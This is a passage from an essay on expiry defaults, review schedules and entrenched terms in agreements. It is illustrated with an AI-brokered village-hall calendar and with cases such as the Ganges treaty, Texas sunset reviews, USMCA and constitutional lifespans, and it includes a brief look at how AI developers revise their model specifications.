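Oh's model helps explain this result. Without a new law, taxes would have risen for most households in January 2026, so the default put pressure on anyone who wanted the cuts to end. Congress reconsidered the cuts on schedule, but one party controlled both houses and the presidency, so the opposition could not block renewal.

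The episode also supports Kysar's 2011 warning that nothing forces Congress to measure the cost of renewing a temporary law against a future in which the law ends. Without that comparison, Kysar argued, Congress doesn't have to face the full cost at each renewal, contrary to what defenders of temporary laws claim. In 2025, Senate Republicans counted the existing cuts as part of the baseline, so extending them appeared to cost almost nothing.

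### The Ganges water treaty

The Ganges treaty between India and Bangladesh has a default that favours one side much more clearly. It took effect on 12 December 1996 for 30 years and governs the dry-season flow at the Farakka Barrage, a dam in India just upstream of the border. Deb, in *India-Bangladesh Ganga water treaty nears expiry*, sets out the formula, which applies to ten-day periods from January to May and measures the flow in cusecs (cubic feet per second):

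- At 70,000 cusecs or less, the countries share the water equally.
- Between 70,000 and 75,000, Bangladesh gets 35,000 and India gets the rest.
- At 75,000 or more, India gets 40,000 and Bangladesh gets the rest.

From 11 March to 10 May, India and Bangladesh are also each entitled to 35,000 cusecs in alternate ten-day periods. If the flow falls below 50,000 cusecs, the two governments must consult immediately, but Scroll.in's *Ganga Water Treaty* notes that Bangladesh has no guaranteed minimum.

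Nilanjan Ghosh, an ecological economist interviewed in National Herald's *A river that binds and divides two neighbours*, says that both countries have kept to the treaty faithfully. Even so, the treaty does not renew automatically, and ETV Bharat's *Ganga Water Treaty Renewal* (2026) reported on 4 December 2026, eight days before the end date, that renewal talks had not begun. It was unclear whether an interim arrangement would be in place when the next dry season began on 1 January.

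The delay has come despite warnings. In August, *India Says Ganga Treaty Talks via Bilateral Mechanism* (2026) reported that an Indian parliamentary panel had urged the government to start renewal talks promptly. Bangladesh had sent two letters, according to ABP Live's *Bangladesh Seeks Renewal Of 1996 Ganga Water Treaty With India*, which quotes a foreign affairs minister asking to extend the existing treaty. Asianet Newsable's *India Bangladesh Discuss Ganga Water Sharing via Joint Commission* reports that Bangladesh's water minister went further in October, calling for a new or revised agreement with a guaranteed share, as in the 1977 agreement. India has replied that such matters belong in the two countries' Joint Rivers Commission.

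Both sides agree that the terms are out of date, but India wants a different correction. ETV Bharat notes that the terms rely on river flows from 1949 to 1988, and that populations have grown and the climate has changed since then. *Delhi corners Dhaka with water diplomacy* (Choubey, 2026) reports that Indian officials plan to let the treaty lapse, keep sharing on the existing terms for now, and seek at least 5,000 more cusecs in the dry season. At a flow of 70,000 cusecs, an extra 5,000 for India would cut Bangladesh's share from 35,000 to 30,000.

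Once the treaty ends, neither country has to keep following it, though rights that arose before the end date survive. ABP Live's *When Treaties Expire* cites the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties for this rule. India will still control the barrage, so it can keep sending the same amount of water as a gesture of goodwill or threaten to send less, and Bangladesh has no similar threat. Bangladesh therefore has much more to lose if negotiations take years.

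India and Bangladesh have been without a Ganges water agreement before. Their 1977 agreement lasted five years, and after two interim arrangements they had none from the late 1980s until 1996. Sheikh Rokon, a Bangladeshi environmentalist, says in Khaleej Times' *Bangladesh presses India for new deal before Ganges water treaty expires* (2026) that at least three rivers almost dried up during those years and that Bangladesh's largest irrigation project stopped working for lack of water. He speaks for one side of the dispute, and drier weather or other dams may have contributed to the shortage.

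The end date of the 1996 Ganges treaty has given India a lawful way to reopen terms it considers outdated, and Bangladesh an occasion to ask for a guarantee. But the negotiators didn't write rules for the period between the treaty's expiry and a new agreement, so India, which is upstream, will decide how much water to release during that time.

### The day after expiry

An AI that controls the hall will have to either lock the door or leave it open on the first evening of year six, even if its instructions have expired. The parties therefore need to choose the default when they sign the original deal, and their choice will affect all their later bargaining.

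Suppose music had 80 evenings and quiet had 20 before the AI brokered the 60-40 split, which suspended the old arrangement for five years. By the end of a later renewal, the village has 35 music households and 65 quiet ones. Assume the two sides now split the gains from agreeing equally, so each gets its default plus half of what is left of the 100 evenings after subtracting both defaults.

| What the AI does after expiry | Default: music, quiet | Likely new deal: music, quiet |
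|---|---|---|
| Restores the old calendar | 80, 20 | 80, 20 |
| Locks the hall | 0, 20 | 40, 60 |
| Leaves the hall open to anyone | 75, 5 | 85, 15 |
| Applies a neutral interim rule | 28, 52 | 38, 62 |

The old calendar uses all 100 evenings, so restoring it leaves nothing to negotiate, and the music households can wait for the deal to expire. Returning to the old rule is the usual default for a temporary law, and it may be reasonable if that rule was fair and the new one was an experiment. But if the compromise was meant to correct an unfair rule, expiry brings the unfairness back.

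If no rule is in force, the hall may be either locked or left open, and each favors a different side. In the table, a locked hall is worth nothing to the music households, but the quiet ones can read at home, which is worth 20 evenings to them. The quiet households can therefore hold out longer, and they get 60 evenings. They would get the same 60 if the village still had 60 music households and only 40 quiet ones, because this default ignores how many people want each use. If the AI leaves the hall open instead, amplified music drowns out the readers on most evenings and the music households do best. India has a similar advantage at Farakka because, as the stronger party, it can take what it wants without anyone's agreement.

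The neutral interim rule in the table divides 80 evenings in proportion to the number of current households on each side, giving 28 to music and 52 to quiet. The hall stays closed for the other 20 evenings until the parties agree. Each side loses a fifth of its proportional share, so both have a reason to negotiate, and the likely result is close to the proportional division of 35 and 65. Underhill and Ayres mention a stronger version, a *penalty default*, in which a deliberately bad law takes effect at expiry to make legislators act.

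Closing the hall for 20 evenings is a tolerable way to press the parties to agree. Withholding a fifth of a river's water or of a supply of donated kidneys would not be, because people who had no part in the delay would suffer. In such cases, the interim rule should distribute everything, and the pressure should come from something else, such as a monthly fee that both governments pay until they agree. The parties could also let an arbiter settle the terms after a fixed period.

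The two sides can also dispute which split is neutral, since one proportional to the number of households favours the larger side and an equal one favours the smaller. Keeping the expired 60/40 split would avoid disruption, but it would favour music and give the music households a reason to delay renegotiating, much as a permanent calendar would. A proportional split also depends on a trustworthy count, so someone other than the side that controls the list of households should be able to check it.

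The interim rule also avoids the deadlock over defaults described earlier, because it doesn't depend on the last agreement. This works only if the AI follows the rule strictly. If the AI kept applying the old calendar as a courtesy while talks continued, the last agreement would become the default again.

The best time to agree on an interim rule is when neither side knows whom it will favour. With 60 music households in 100 and *d* = 0.03, music is sure to keep its majority for three years. If the first deal lasts three years, the music side can safely demand a default that gives the majority everything. If it lasts five, music households could be down to 45 by the end, and the same default might leave them with no evenings.

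## Review schedules, triggers and automatic adjustment

Parties who want their deal to stay in force can still arrange to adjust it as circumstances change. They can schedule reviews, name an event that will reopen the deal, or write a formula that changes the terms automatically.

### Three designs and their usual failures

With a fixed-date review, the households might meet every four years to compare the hall's calendar with a new count. Such meetings tend to become a formality because the old terms continue if nobody acts. People who are busy, or who gain from the old terms, can approve them without looking at the count.

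A trigger avoids meetings in years when little has changed, but it gives both sides a reason to fight over the measurement. If the arrival of the 45th quiet household opens a review, the village has to decide whether a couple who come only at weekends count as a household, and whether a family that loves string quartets counts as quiet. Everyone can also see the threshold approaching. At *d* = 0.03, the number of quiet households takes at least two years to rise from 40 to 45, which leaves plenty of time to argue about definitions or discourage a sale.

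*Automatic adjustment* changes the terms by formula, without a vote. The most common kind is *indexing*, which ties an amount to a published figure such as the level of consumer prices. Its weakness is that the formula still applies when it no longer suits the circumstances. If the households tie their heating contributions to the price of oil and then install a heat pump, their payments will still depend on the price of a fuel they no longer burn. The US Congress made a mistake of this kind in 1972, when it adopted a formula for Social Security pensions that counted inflation twice for people who had not yet retired. High inflation then raised new pensions much faster than Congress had intended, and Congress replaced the formula in 1977.

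Kysar, whose earlier work criticised expiry dates, prefers automatic adjustment. She argues in *Dynamic Legislation* (2019) that laws which adjust themselves are less exposed to political pressure than laws which force Congress to act by a deadline. US tax brackets already follow inflation, and some unemployment benefits depend on a state's unemployment rate. The drawback is that drafters need a lot of information at the start, so she thinks the method works best where they can find a good numerical index. The hall can use its count of households as an index, but no index would measure how much the choir matters to its members.

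Even a reliable number may measure the wrong thing. Kysar describes a 2017 proposal to shrink that year's tax cuts automatically if the economy grew too slowly. Few people would have disputed the growth figure, but growth depends on much besides taxes, and a recession that began abroad could have triggered a tax increase just when households had less money.

### How often to review

A simple model gives a rough idea of how often the parties should meet. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Each review costs *c* and makes the terms fit perfectly, after which the yearly harm from outdated terms grows steadily at rate *k*. If reviews take place every *T* years, they cost *c*/*T* a year. The harm rises from 0 to *kT* between reviews, so it averages *kT*/2. The total cost per year is

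*c*/*T* + *kT*/2.

Making the interval slightly longer reduces the first term at the rate *c*/*T*² and increases the second at the rate *k*/2. The total is lowest when these rates are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/*k*).

With *c* = 8 and *k* = 1, the best interval is four years and the total cost is 4 a year. If AI reduces *c* to a quarter of that, 2, the best interval only halves, to two years, and the total cost falls to 2 a year.

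The parties don't need to find the exact best interval. In the first case, reviewing every three or five years raises the total by less than 5 per cent, and reviewing every eight years raises it by only 25 per cent.

In the hall, *k* depends on drift. At *d* = 0.03, up to three more evenings each year are assigned to the wrong side. If each of them does as much harm as wasting 50 hours of the villagers' time a year, then *k* = 150, and a meeting that takes 300 hours in total is best held every two years. If AI mediation reduced that to 25 hours, the best interval would be about seven months. These are the shortest intervals the model gives, because *d* is the fastest that views can move. If only one household a year changed sides, the 300-hour meeting would be best held about every three and a half years.

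The review interval also depends on whether views drift steadily in one direction or wander at random. If they wander, later movements partly cancel earlier ones, so the expected gap grows only with the square root of time. For harm of *s*√*t* after *t* years, the same method gives *T* = (3*c*/*s*)^(2/3). With *c* = 8 and *s* = 1, *T* is about 8.3 years, compared with four under steady drift, although the harm after one year is the same in both cases.

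### Shocks, strategy and attention

Sudden shocks fit the model badly. Suppose each year brings a one-in-ten chance of an event, such as a doubled heating bill, that immediately adds 6 to the yearly harm. On average this is equivalent to raising *k* from 1 to 1.6, which shortens the best interval from four years to about 3.2. But if the bill doubles just after a review, the village still has unsuitable terms for about three years. A trigger tied to the heating bill would open a review immediately. The scheduled reviews could then deal with gradual drift, which no single event reveals.

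The model also assumes that people behave the same way whether or not a review is near. If one count settles the calendar for four years, an extra evening a year is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 ≈ 3.44 evenings at β = 0.9. The music households would therefore gain from a trick such as lodging musical cousins in the village during the month of the count, even if the trouble of doing so were equivalent to losing 2.5 evenings. With two-year reviews, the extra evening would be worth only 1.9 evenings, less than the trouble. The AI could discourage the trick further by averaging the count over the whole interval, since cousins who stay for one month in 48 would barely affect the result.

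Frequent reviews may encourage another kind of strategy, though. A quiet household that would happily tolerate an extra concert may object to it if a review is coming, in case its neighbours conclude that it needs fewer quiet evenings. If a review is always close, households may stop doing such favours altogether.

People's attention is also limited, and AI does less to change that. In the earlier example, AI reduces *c* from 8 to 2 and the parties meet every two years instead of four. If they are so inattentive that each review corrects only half of the misfit, the harm eventually swings between 2 and 4 and averages 3. Reviews add 1 a year, so the total is 4, the same as before AI reduced *c*. The AI could do the counting and call a meeting only when the calendar was several evenings out. The villagers would then save their attention for real decisions, but they would depend on the AI to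 notice what had changed.

### Sunset reviews in American states

The state sunset laws mentioned earlier usually combine a scheduled review with an expiry date, so their record is better evidence of the combined effect than of the effect of review alone.

In Texas, a commission of ten legislators and two members of the public examines each agency, usually every 12 years, and the agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. The commission starts by asking whether the state still needs the agency. According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?*, about 30 staff carry out the reviews, which usually take three to eight months each. Staff interview officials, collect public comments and publish recommendations before a hearing.

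The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) counts 603 reviews of agencies and programmes since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and consolidated another 54, or about one for every six reviews. Outright abolition has become rare. Mulverhill's *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (2017) counted 38, so the state abolished only four more in the next eight years.

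Closures measure only part of what a review achieves. The legislature has adopted 80 per cent of the commission's proposed changes to the law since 2001. By its own estimate, the commission returns $17 for every dollar the state spends on it, but that figure relies partly on forecasts. Almost all the savings it claims for 2025, for example, are expected in the prison system over the following five years.

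An agency's work may continue after the agency closes. In 2025, the Texas legislature passed neither of two bills to continue the state's Lottery Commission. The commission closed, but another department took over the lottery. Some agencies are too important to close. When Texas legislators went home in 2009 without renewing the Department of Transportation and several other agencies, the governor had to call them back for a special session.

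Other states show a similar pattern. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collects results from 11 states, mostly from 2005 to 2014. Of 505 reviews, 104 ended in elimination. Ohio accounted for 79 of these because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the rate was about 11 per cent, and four of the states eliminated nothing. Baugus and Bose also cite a comparison by Jonathan Waller in which states with sunset laws spent slightly less than other states, but the difference was not statistically significant. A single review can take several thousand hours of work.

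Baugus and Bose think legislatures keep holding reviews that close so few agencies because the threat of closure gives them bargaining power. In their account, agencies answer to the governor from day to day and drift toward the governor's wishes, while most state legislatures meet only part-time. A threat to cut a whole department's budget is too drastic to be believable. A threat to close one agency is believable as long as legislators occasionally carry it out, as Texas did with its dental board. Baugus and Bose first suspected that legislators used the threat to extract donations and favours from interest groups, but they found only some opportunities for this and little sign that it was the main purpose.

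The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from bargaining theory and legislators' own remarks. The study did not measure whether agencies' policies moved closer to what legislatures wanted. Still, the explanation suggests a use for reviews when an AI runs the hall. Its operator decides every day how to apply unclear terms, much as a governor directs an agency. A review would give the villagers more influence over those decisions if they could replace the operator afterwards.

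### The Voting Rights Act

Lawmakers can review a law at length and still leave its most outdated part alone. The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and counties to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. The formula for selecting them originally covered places that had used a literacy test or similar device in November 1964, and where fewer than half of voting-age residents had registered or had voted in that year's presidential election.

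Congress intended the approval rule to last five years, but renewed it in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006. The first two renewals added election figures from 1968 and 1972, and the last two added none. The 2006 renewal, which was meant to run for 25 years, passed the Senate 98 to 0. Its formula still relied on figures from elections held more than 30 years earlier.

The Supreme Court warned in 2009 that these data were out of date. Congress left the formula as it was, and in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) the Court struck it down by five votes to four. The approval rule survived, but without a formula it applied almost nowhere, and Congress has not agreed on a new formula.

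The 2006 review of the Voting Rights Act was more than a formality. Congress held 21 hearings and compiled more than 15,000 pages of evidence, most of it about whether voters still needed protection. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in 2013, cited a study showing that the covered places had less than a quarter of the country's population but 56 per cent of the successful lawsuits under another part of the Act. She thought the old formula still identified roughly the right places. The majority replied, in effect, that Congress could not justify a present burden with figures about literacy tests and turnout from the 1960s and 1970s.

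A new formula would have added some places and released others, which would have given their representatives a reason to vote against the whole bill. That may be why Congress kept the old formula. Reviewers of an AI-brokered deal could be similarly tempted to confirm a popular arrangement without recalculating the one number they would disagree about. They could guard against this by agreeing at the start that certain figures lapse unless someone recalculates them, even if everything else continues.

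### Limited terms in treaties

In *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), the political scientist Koremenos models a limited term as a way for states to learn how an agreement divides its gains. States that can't predict the division sign for a limited time, see who benefits, and then renegotiate. If results vary greatly from year to year by chance, states learn less and have less reason to go through another negotiation.

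The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of her cases, took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years. Some states without nuclear weapons were unwilling to renounce them permanently before they knew what burdens the treaty would impose. In 1995, the members extended it indefinitely. A trial period can therefore lead to permanent terms, which members can no longer end by withholding renewal.

In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos tested her theory on a random sample of 149 agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security. States were more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they were more uncertain about its future effects. This is good evidence about what negotiators choose, but it doesn't show whether time limits made the agreements fairer or helped them survive.

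### The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) is a recent test of combining a review with a distant end date. It replaced NAFTA, which had no end date. Brookings' *When dispute settlement falters restoring legal certainty in USMCA* notes that NAFTA's permanence let businesses make long-term investments with confidence but made its terms hard to update. US negotiators first proposed a five-year sunset clause for the new agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review*. The three countries settled on a 16-year term from July 2020, with a joint review after six years.

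If all three countries had agreed at that review, they would have extended the agreement for another 16 years. On 1 July 2026, Mexico and Canada supported an extension, but the United States declined to renew the agreement "in its current form". According to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026), the agreement stays fully in force until 1 July 2036, and the countries must review it every year until then. Their heads of government can extend it at any time by confirming in writing that they want to.

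This review was more than a formality. The US administration said it would not "rubber stamp" the agreement (Baker McKenzie, 2026), and complained about trade deficits and Chinese investment in Mexico. Japan Today's *U.S. declines to extend North American trade deal* adds that US negotiators wanted vehicles built in North America to have 50 per cent US content. Barron Esper and Sands (2026), in *USMCA review reviewed*, called the review a procedural success. That seems right, because the parties met on the agreed date and the agreement survived one party's refusal to extend it.

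It has done much less to settle the dispute. The Rio Times' *Mexico Tariff Deal Won’t Replace Trade Pact* (2026) reported on 4 December that the countries had still not agreed on an extension. Uno TV's *México y EE. UU. mantienen negociación del T-MEC* quotes Mexico's president as saying that the number of US complaints to Mexico grew from 54 to almost 90. The next review is due on 1 July 2027.

A party loses little at first by refusing, because the agreement continues and the party can keep pressing its demands. The pressure on the others grows as the end date approaches. If the agreement is worth the same amount every year and β = 0.9, the years after 2036 make up 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of a permanent agreement's value in 2026. The share at risk rises to 59 per cent by 2031 and 81 per cent by 2034. A country that depends heavily on the agreement may therefore concede more at each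 review, even if the trade itself has not changed.

The Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) warns that the United States could use the annual reviews to demand concessions, and that companies may put off investment in the meantime. Percival (2026), in *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*, also writes of years of uncertainty for investment and hiring. These are reasonable predictions, not measurements of lost investment.

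The effect of the reviews would be hard to isolate anyway, because the United States has also applied pressure outside them. In August, it imposed extra duties of 50 per cent on certain Canadian goods, including goods that qualify for preferential treatment under the agreement (The Rio Times, *US-Canada Tariff Talks Face a 50% Deadline*, 2026). A review clause offers little security if one party can do this between reviews. An AI enforcer could block such steps in the village hall, but a party could still refuse every extension in the hope of better terms.

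One partial remedy is to make a refusal more informative. According to the Congressional Research Service, US law requires the trade representative to report to Congress before each joint review on how the agreement is working and whether the country should extend it. The households could likewise require any side that refuses an extension to name the changes it would accept, and bar it from adding new demands until the next review.

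### How AI developers revise their own rules

AI developers publish documents about how their models should behave. These documents can affect whose interests a model considers when it brokers a compromise and which terms it will propose.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company expects to revise it as its understanding improves, and accepts that parts may look badly wrong in retrospect. Anthropic decides when to begin a revision, and it set no date for the next version. It asks current Claude models for their views and has said it wants more formal ways of doing so. It also sought comments from outside experts.

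OpenAI issues its Model Spec in dated versions and revised it several times during 2025. That year it asked more than 1,000 people how models should respond to contested requests, compared their answers with the Model Spec, and adopted some of the changes the comparison suggested. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to accept. The 2025 versions set no fixed date for a review.

Both companies therefore rely on their own discretion, without a binding schedule, trigger or formula. There is a good argument for discretion while the technology changes so quickly. In the interval model, a high *k* means that revision should be frequent, and a 12-year cycle like the one in Texas would be far too slow. But frequent revision doesn't ensure that a developer will examine the parts it would rather leave alone, and users can't make it do so.

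A model trained to follow a document may approve of it because of that training, just as people whose tastes an AI has preserved may ask to keep them. The model's comments on the document can still expose contradictions or unclear passages. They are much weaker evidence that the document suits the people it affects, so developers need to ask those people too.

A developer could also alter a local compromise by revising the model, even if nothing in the village had changed. If a new version gave more weight to minorities, the same 60 music and 40 quiet households might get a calendar of 55 music evenings and 45 quiet ones. A trigger based on the number of households would miss this, and *d* would be zero. The village could instead treat any change of model or governing document as a trigger. Before the new version came into use, someone would run the latest count through both versions, and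 the households would meet if the calendars differed. The developer would have to keep the old model available long enough for this comparison.

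## Permanent terms against revisable terms

Reviews, triggers and formulas all let later parties change what earlier ones agreed. Some parties will sign only if nobody can change the terms later. Lawyers call a term *entrenched* when it is harder to change than ordinary terms, and nobody can change the most entrenched terms at all.

### The case for permanence

Suppose the quiet households gave the village the land its hall stands on, in return for 40 evenings a year. They can't take the land back, so they want a promise that nobody can take back the evenings. More generally, people who give something up for good will want a return that lasts.

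Some deals don't need permanent terms. The music households give up 40 evenings and get 60 in the same year, so neither side needs a promise about the year after. This works because each side's concession recurs, and a side that stops getting its return can stop making its concession. A side can't do that after handing over land, giving up weapons or admitting new members who can vote. The argument for permanent terms therefore applies mainly where the concession is hard to reverse.

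A promise that others can revise is also worth less to the person who receives it. At β = 0.9, one evening a year forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 evenings today. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the majority will cancel it for good, the value falls to

1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 5.3.

The quiet households would then part with only about half as much land.

A permanent promise helps the quiet households more than it hurts the music households, even though every evening one side loses goes to the other. With the square-root utility of the coin-toss example, losing all 40 evenings would lower the quiet side's utility by √0.4 ≈ 0.63, nearly three times the 1 − √0.6 ≈ 0.23 that the music side would gain. The village could also promise to pay for the land if it ever cancelled the evenings, which would make permanence less important wherever money is a good substitute.

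When a population is changing, the most important argument concerns minorities that shrink. At *d* = 0.03, a group with 40 per cent of the households could have 10 per cent after ten years. By then it may have lost the bargaining power it once had, so a promise that the majority can revise may fail just when the group needs it.

Entrenchment can also protect a privileged group that is shrinking, as critics say Lebanon's fixed ratio does. One answer is to entrench what a group needs to continue, such as enough evenings to keep a reading circle going, instead of its original share. People will disagree about what a group needs, but a guarantee based on need doesn't automatically become a privilege when the group shrinks.

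### Jefferson's nineteen years

The first argument for revision is that permanent terms bind people who never agreed to them. Jefferson argued in a letter of 6 September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use and profit from property without owning it. Jefferson reasoned that if the dead could make the land liable for their debts, it would belong to them rather than to the living.

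Jefferson worked out how long a generation's decisions should last. He imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, at 22 for 33 years, and so on. Real populations lose and gain members daily, so he let the term run until a majority of the adults who made the decision had died. Using the French naturalist Buffon's table of deaths, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any given time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

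Jefferson applied the limit to public debts and then to every law and constitution. He wrote that enforcing a law or constitution for longer would be "an act of force, and not of right". He thought the power to repeal old laws was not enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can all prevent a repeal that most people want.

The same rule gives a different term for the village hall. If five of the original 100 households sell each year, half will have left after ten years, so the calendar should lapse then. An AI with a list of residents could track actual departures instead of using a table.

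Jefferson's proposal has a problem on its own terms, though. Someone who turned 21 the day after the vote would be 40 before they had a say. If a law needs consent to be binding, a 19-year law is already an act of force against that person on its second day.

In his reply of 4 February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison argued that majority rule isn't a law of nature, so people must first have agreed unanimously to let majorities decide. If silence could never count as agreement, every new adult would have to consent expressly to majority rule, or everyone would have to pass every law again unanimously. Madison saw no way to avoid this except *tacit assent*, which treats people as accepting established laws unless they expressly object.

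He also divided public acts into three kinds and gave separate objections for each:

- A constitution that kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage new factions, and risk leaving the country without a government if nobody renewed it in time.
- Some debts and other commitments benefit later generations. The living enjoy improvements that the dead made, and owe something for them. A war fought to repel a conqueror may also take longer than 19 years to pay for.
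- If ordinary laws expired, most property rights would go with them. Property would lose value as the date approached, and those who were quickest to exploit the uncertainty would gain at other people's expense.

Madison still wanted Congress to keep the principle in view as a curb on unjust burdens. His account of debt contains a test for such burdens: the living should not owe more than the dead gave them.

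An AI weakens some of these objections. It can apply an interim rule on the day a deal expires, so the parties need not fear a gap. It can also ask every new household to accept or reject the terms instead of treating silence as assent. But somebody would still have to decide what happens to households that refuse, and an AI would not make falling property values any less of a problem.

### New knowledge and old mistakes

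Even people who agreed to the terms may come to regret them when they learn something new. If cheap soundproof panels let the villagers play music in one half of the hall and read in the other, a permanent calendar would still keep the musicians out for 40 evenings a year, even though the readers could no longer hear them.

Some new opinions are no improvement, and a majority can easily present its own interests as new knowledge. That is a reason to slow revision, which is possible without forbidding it. In Norway, for example, one parliament must propose a constitutional amendment and a later one, after an election, must pass it by a two-thirds majority. A passing enthusiasm is unlikely to last that long, but the panels would still work after the delay.

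Permanence also makes mistakes more harmful. At β = 0.9, a mistake that does harm of 1 every year does total harm of 10 if nobody can ever correct it, and about 4.1 if the parties correct it after five years.

Revision can also introduce mistakes. A village that drops a good term can usually restore it, but not if what the term protected has since disappeared. A choir that disbands when it loses its evenings, for example, may never re-form. The risk of irreversible loss therefore supports permanence when changing the term would cause the loss, and revision when keeping the term would cause it.

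### How long constitutions last

National constitutions are the closest large-scale test of terms that people meant to last. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) studied every independent state from 1789 to 2006 and found 792 new constitutional systems, of which 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years, and the estimates imply that half of all constitutions end by age 18 and only 19 per cent reach 50. Constitutions lasted 32 years on average in Western Europe, about 12 in Latin America and about 10 in Africa.

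*The Endurance of National Constitutions* puts the median lifespan of national constitutions at 19 years, the same age at which Jefferson thought a constitution should expire. This is a coincidence, because hardly any of these constitutions ended on a planned date. Wars, coups and regime changes ended many of them.

*Book Review*, a blog post about the book, objects that the Dominican Republic and Haiti pull the average down because they have replaced their constitutions unusually often. The 2007 figures suggest that the effect is small. The two countries account for 53 of the 792 constitutions, and even if all 53 had lasted no time at all, excluding them would raise the average only from 17 years to about 18.

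*Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) describes three features that help a constitution survive. *Inclusion* means many citizens and groups take part in making the constitution, so more people know its terms and will defend them. *Flexibility* means people can adapt it, by formal amendment or through the courts. *Specificity* is the amount of detail it contains.

The most striking result in the 2007 study was that a constitution that was easy to amend (one standard deviation above the average) had a 70 per cent chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13 per cent for one that was hard to amend (one standard deviation below). Norway's 1814 constitution fits this pattern. Scholars have counted 316 amendments to it, which extended the vote to more people, loosened the ties between church and state, and helped turn a constitutional monarchy into a parliamentary system.

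But this doesn't prove that easy amendment makes constitutions last. The pressures that lead a country to amend its constitution can also lead it to replace it, so instead of simply counting amendments, Elkins and colleagues estimated how much amendment each formal procedure would produce if everything else were average. Countries don't choose their procedures at random, though. Trust between the parties may explain both why they accept an easy procedure and why their constitution lasts, while parties that expect to be cheated will want vetoes and may end up fighting anyway.

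The relationship is also partly a matter of definition. The study counts a change as an amendment if it follows the constitution's own procedure, and usually as a replacement if it doesn't. South Korea has completely overhauled its constitution by formal amendment. If its amendment procedure had been more rigid, the study might have counted the same changes as a replacement.

Later work by the same researchers adds to the doubts. Ginsburg and Melton call measuring flexibility "deceptively difficult", because countries differ in how large a majority they require and how many bodies must agree, and some have different rules for different clauses. The role of detail is also uncertain. In 2007 the researchers expected longer constitutions to be less durable, but found them slightly more durable. They now suggest that detail shows the parties could agree, makes breaches clearer and gives interest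 groups a stake. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), a chapter of the book, also notes that the oldest constitution, that of the United States, is short on all three features. It compares the document to Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 despite smoking.

The survival of a document may not mean much to a minority that relies on one clause, because that clause can still be amended. The 2007 study says flexibility helps constitutions last partly because ambitious leaders can amend them instead of replacing them. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia stayed in office longer by amending their constitutions' term limits, whereas Hugo Chávez replaced Venezuela's constitution.

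### Fixing the procedure and leaving the terms open

People who can't agree on a calendar may still agree on how to choose one. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that unanimity is easier to reach on rules than on policies. The households could therefore make the procedure permanent and leave the number of evenings open to revision.

This leaves open who may change the procedure. If a simple majority can, the procedure is no more secure than the calendar. If it takes two thirds, somebody may want to change that requirement too, which raises the same question again at every level.

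Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, look for voting rules that would not be voted out under their own requirements. In their model, members first choose how many votes a proposal needs to pass, knowing only how likely they are to favour change. A rule that needs *s* votes is *self-stable* if fewer than *s* members would prefer any given alternative number.

One of their examples has five voters, who could be the hall's committee. Three members each have a 1/2 chance of favouring any proposed change, one has a 3/8 chance, and the most cautious has a 3/16 chance. Each wants to be on the winning side as often as possible. To find the best threshold, a member can consider each possible number of supporters and work out whether he or she would probably be among them. If exactly two members support a change, each of the first three is slightly more likely than not to be one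 of the two, so they want a threshold of two votes. By the same reasoning, the fourth member wants a threshold of three votes and the fifth wants four.

| Votes needed | Who would vote to change this number | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | It rises |
| 2 | The two cautious members | It rises to 3 |
| 3 | The three members with even chances | It falls to 2 |
| 4 | Everyone but the most cautious member | It falls to 3 |
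| 5 | All five | It falls |

Every threshold can be voted out under its own rule, so the committee could switch between two and three votes forever. It can prevent this by requiring more votes to change the threshold than to make ordinary decisions. If a change takes four votes, the three members who want a threshold of two can't get it, and the three-vote rule survives. In the published version, *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), Barbera and Jackson call constitutions that use one rule for both purposes "dangerously simplistic".

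In California, for example, school bond measures needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot proposition. Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55 per cent in 2000. It passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote, which would not have been enough to pass a school bond even under the new rule.

Barbera and Jackson prove that requiring a simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity to change that rule is self-stable in every group. No further rule is needed to protect the unanimity requirement, because changing it also takes unanimity, but one objector can then keep the procedure in place forever. A requirement short of unanimity may or may not be stable. In another of their examples, 11 of 16 voters want to lower the threshold for ordinary decisions below a simple majority, which is enough to change the rule even if doing so takes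 two-thirds of the vote.

Their model also assumes a fixed population, and a single sale can change the result. If the committee's fourth member leaves and somebody with a 1/2 chance of favouring change takes the seat, four members want a threshold of three votes, so simple majority needs no special protection. The opposite sale would make a stable committee unstable, even though the other four members had not changed. A self-stable rule will last, but it is not necessarily fair.

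### The anchor and the compact

Parshall (2026) proposes a similar division for AI systems in a forum post he wrote with the model Claude Opus 4.6. Like Freedman, he wants to avoid value lock-in. His design therefore has a small fixed part, the *anchor*, and leaves everything else to a negotiable *compact*.

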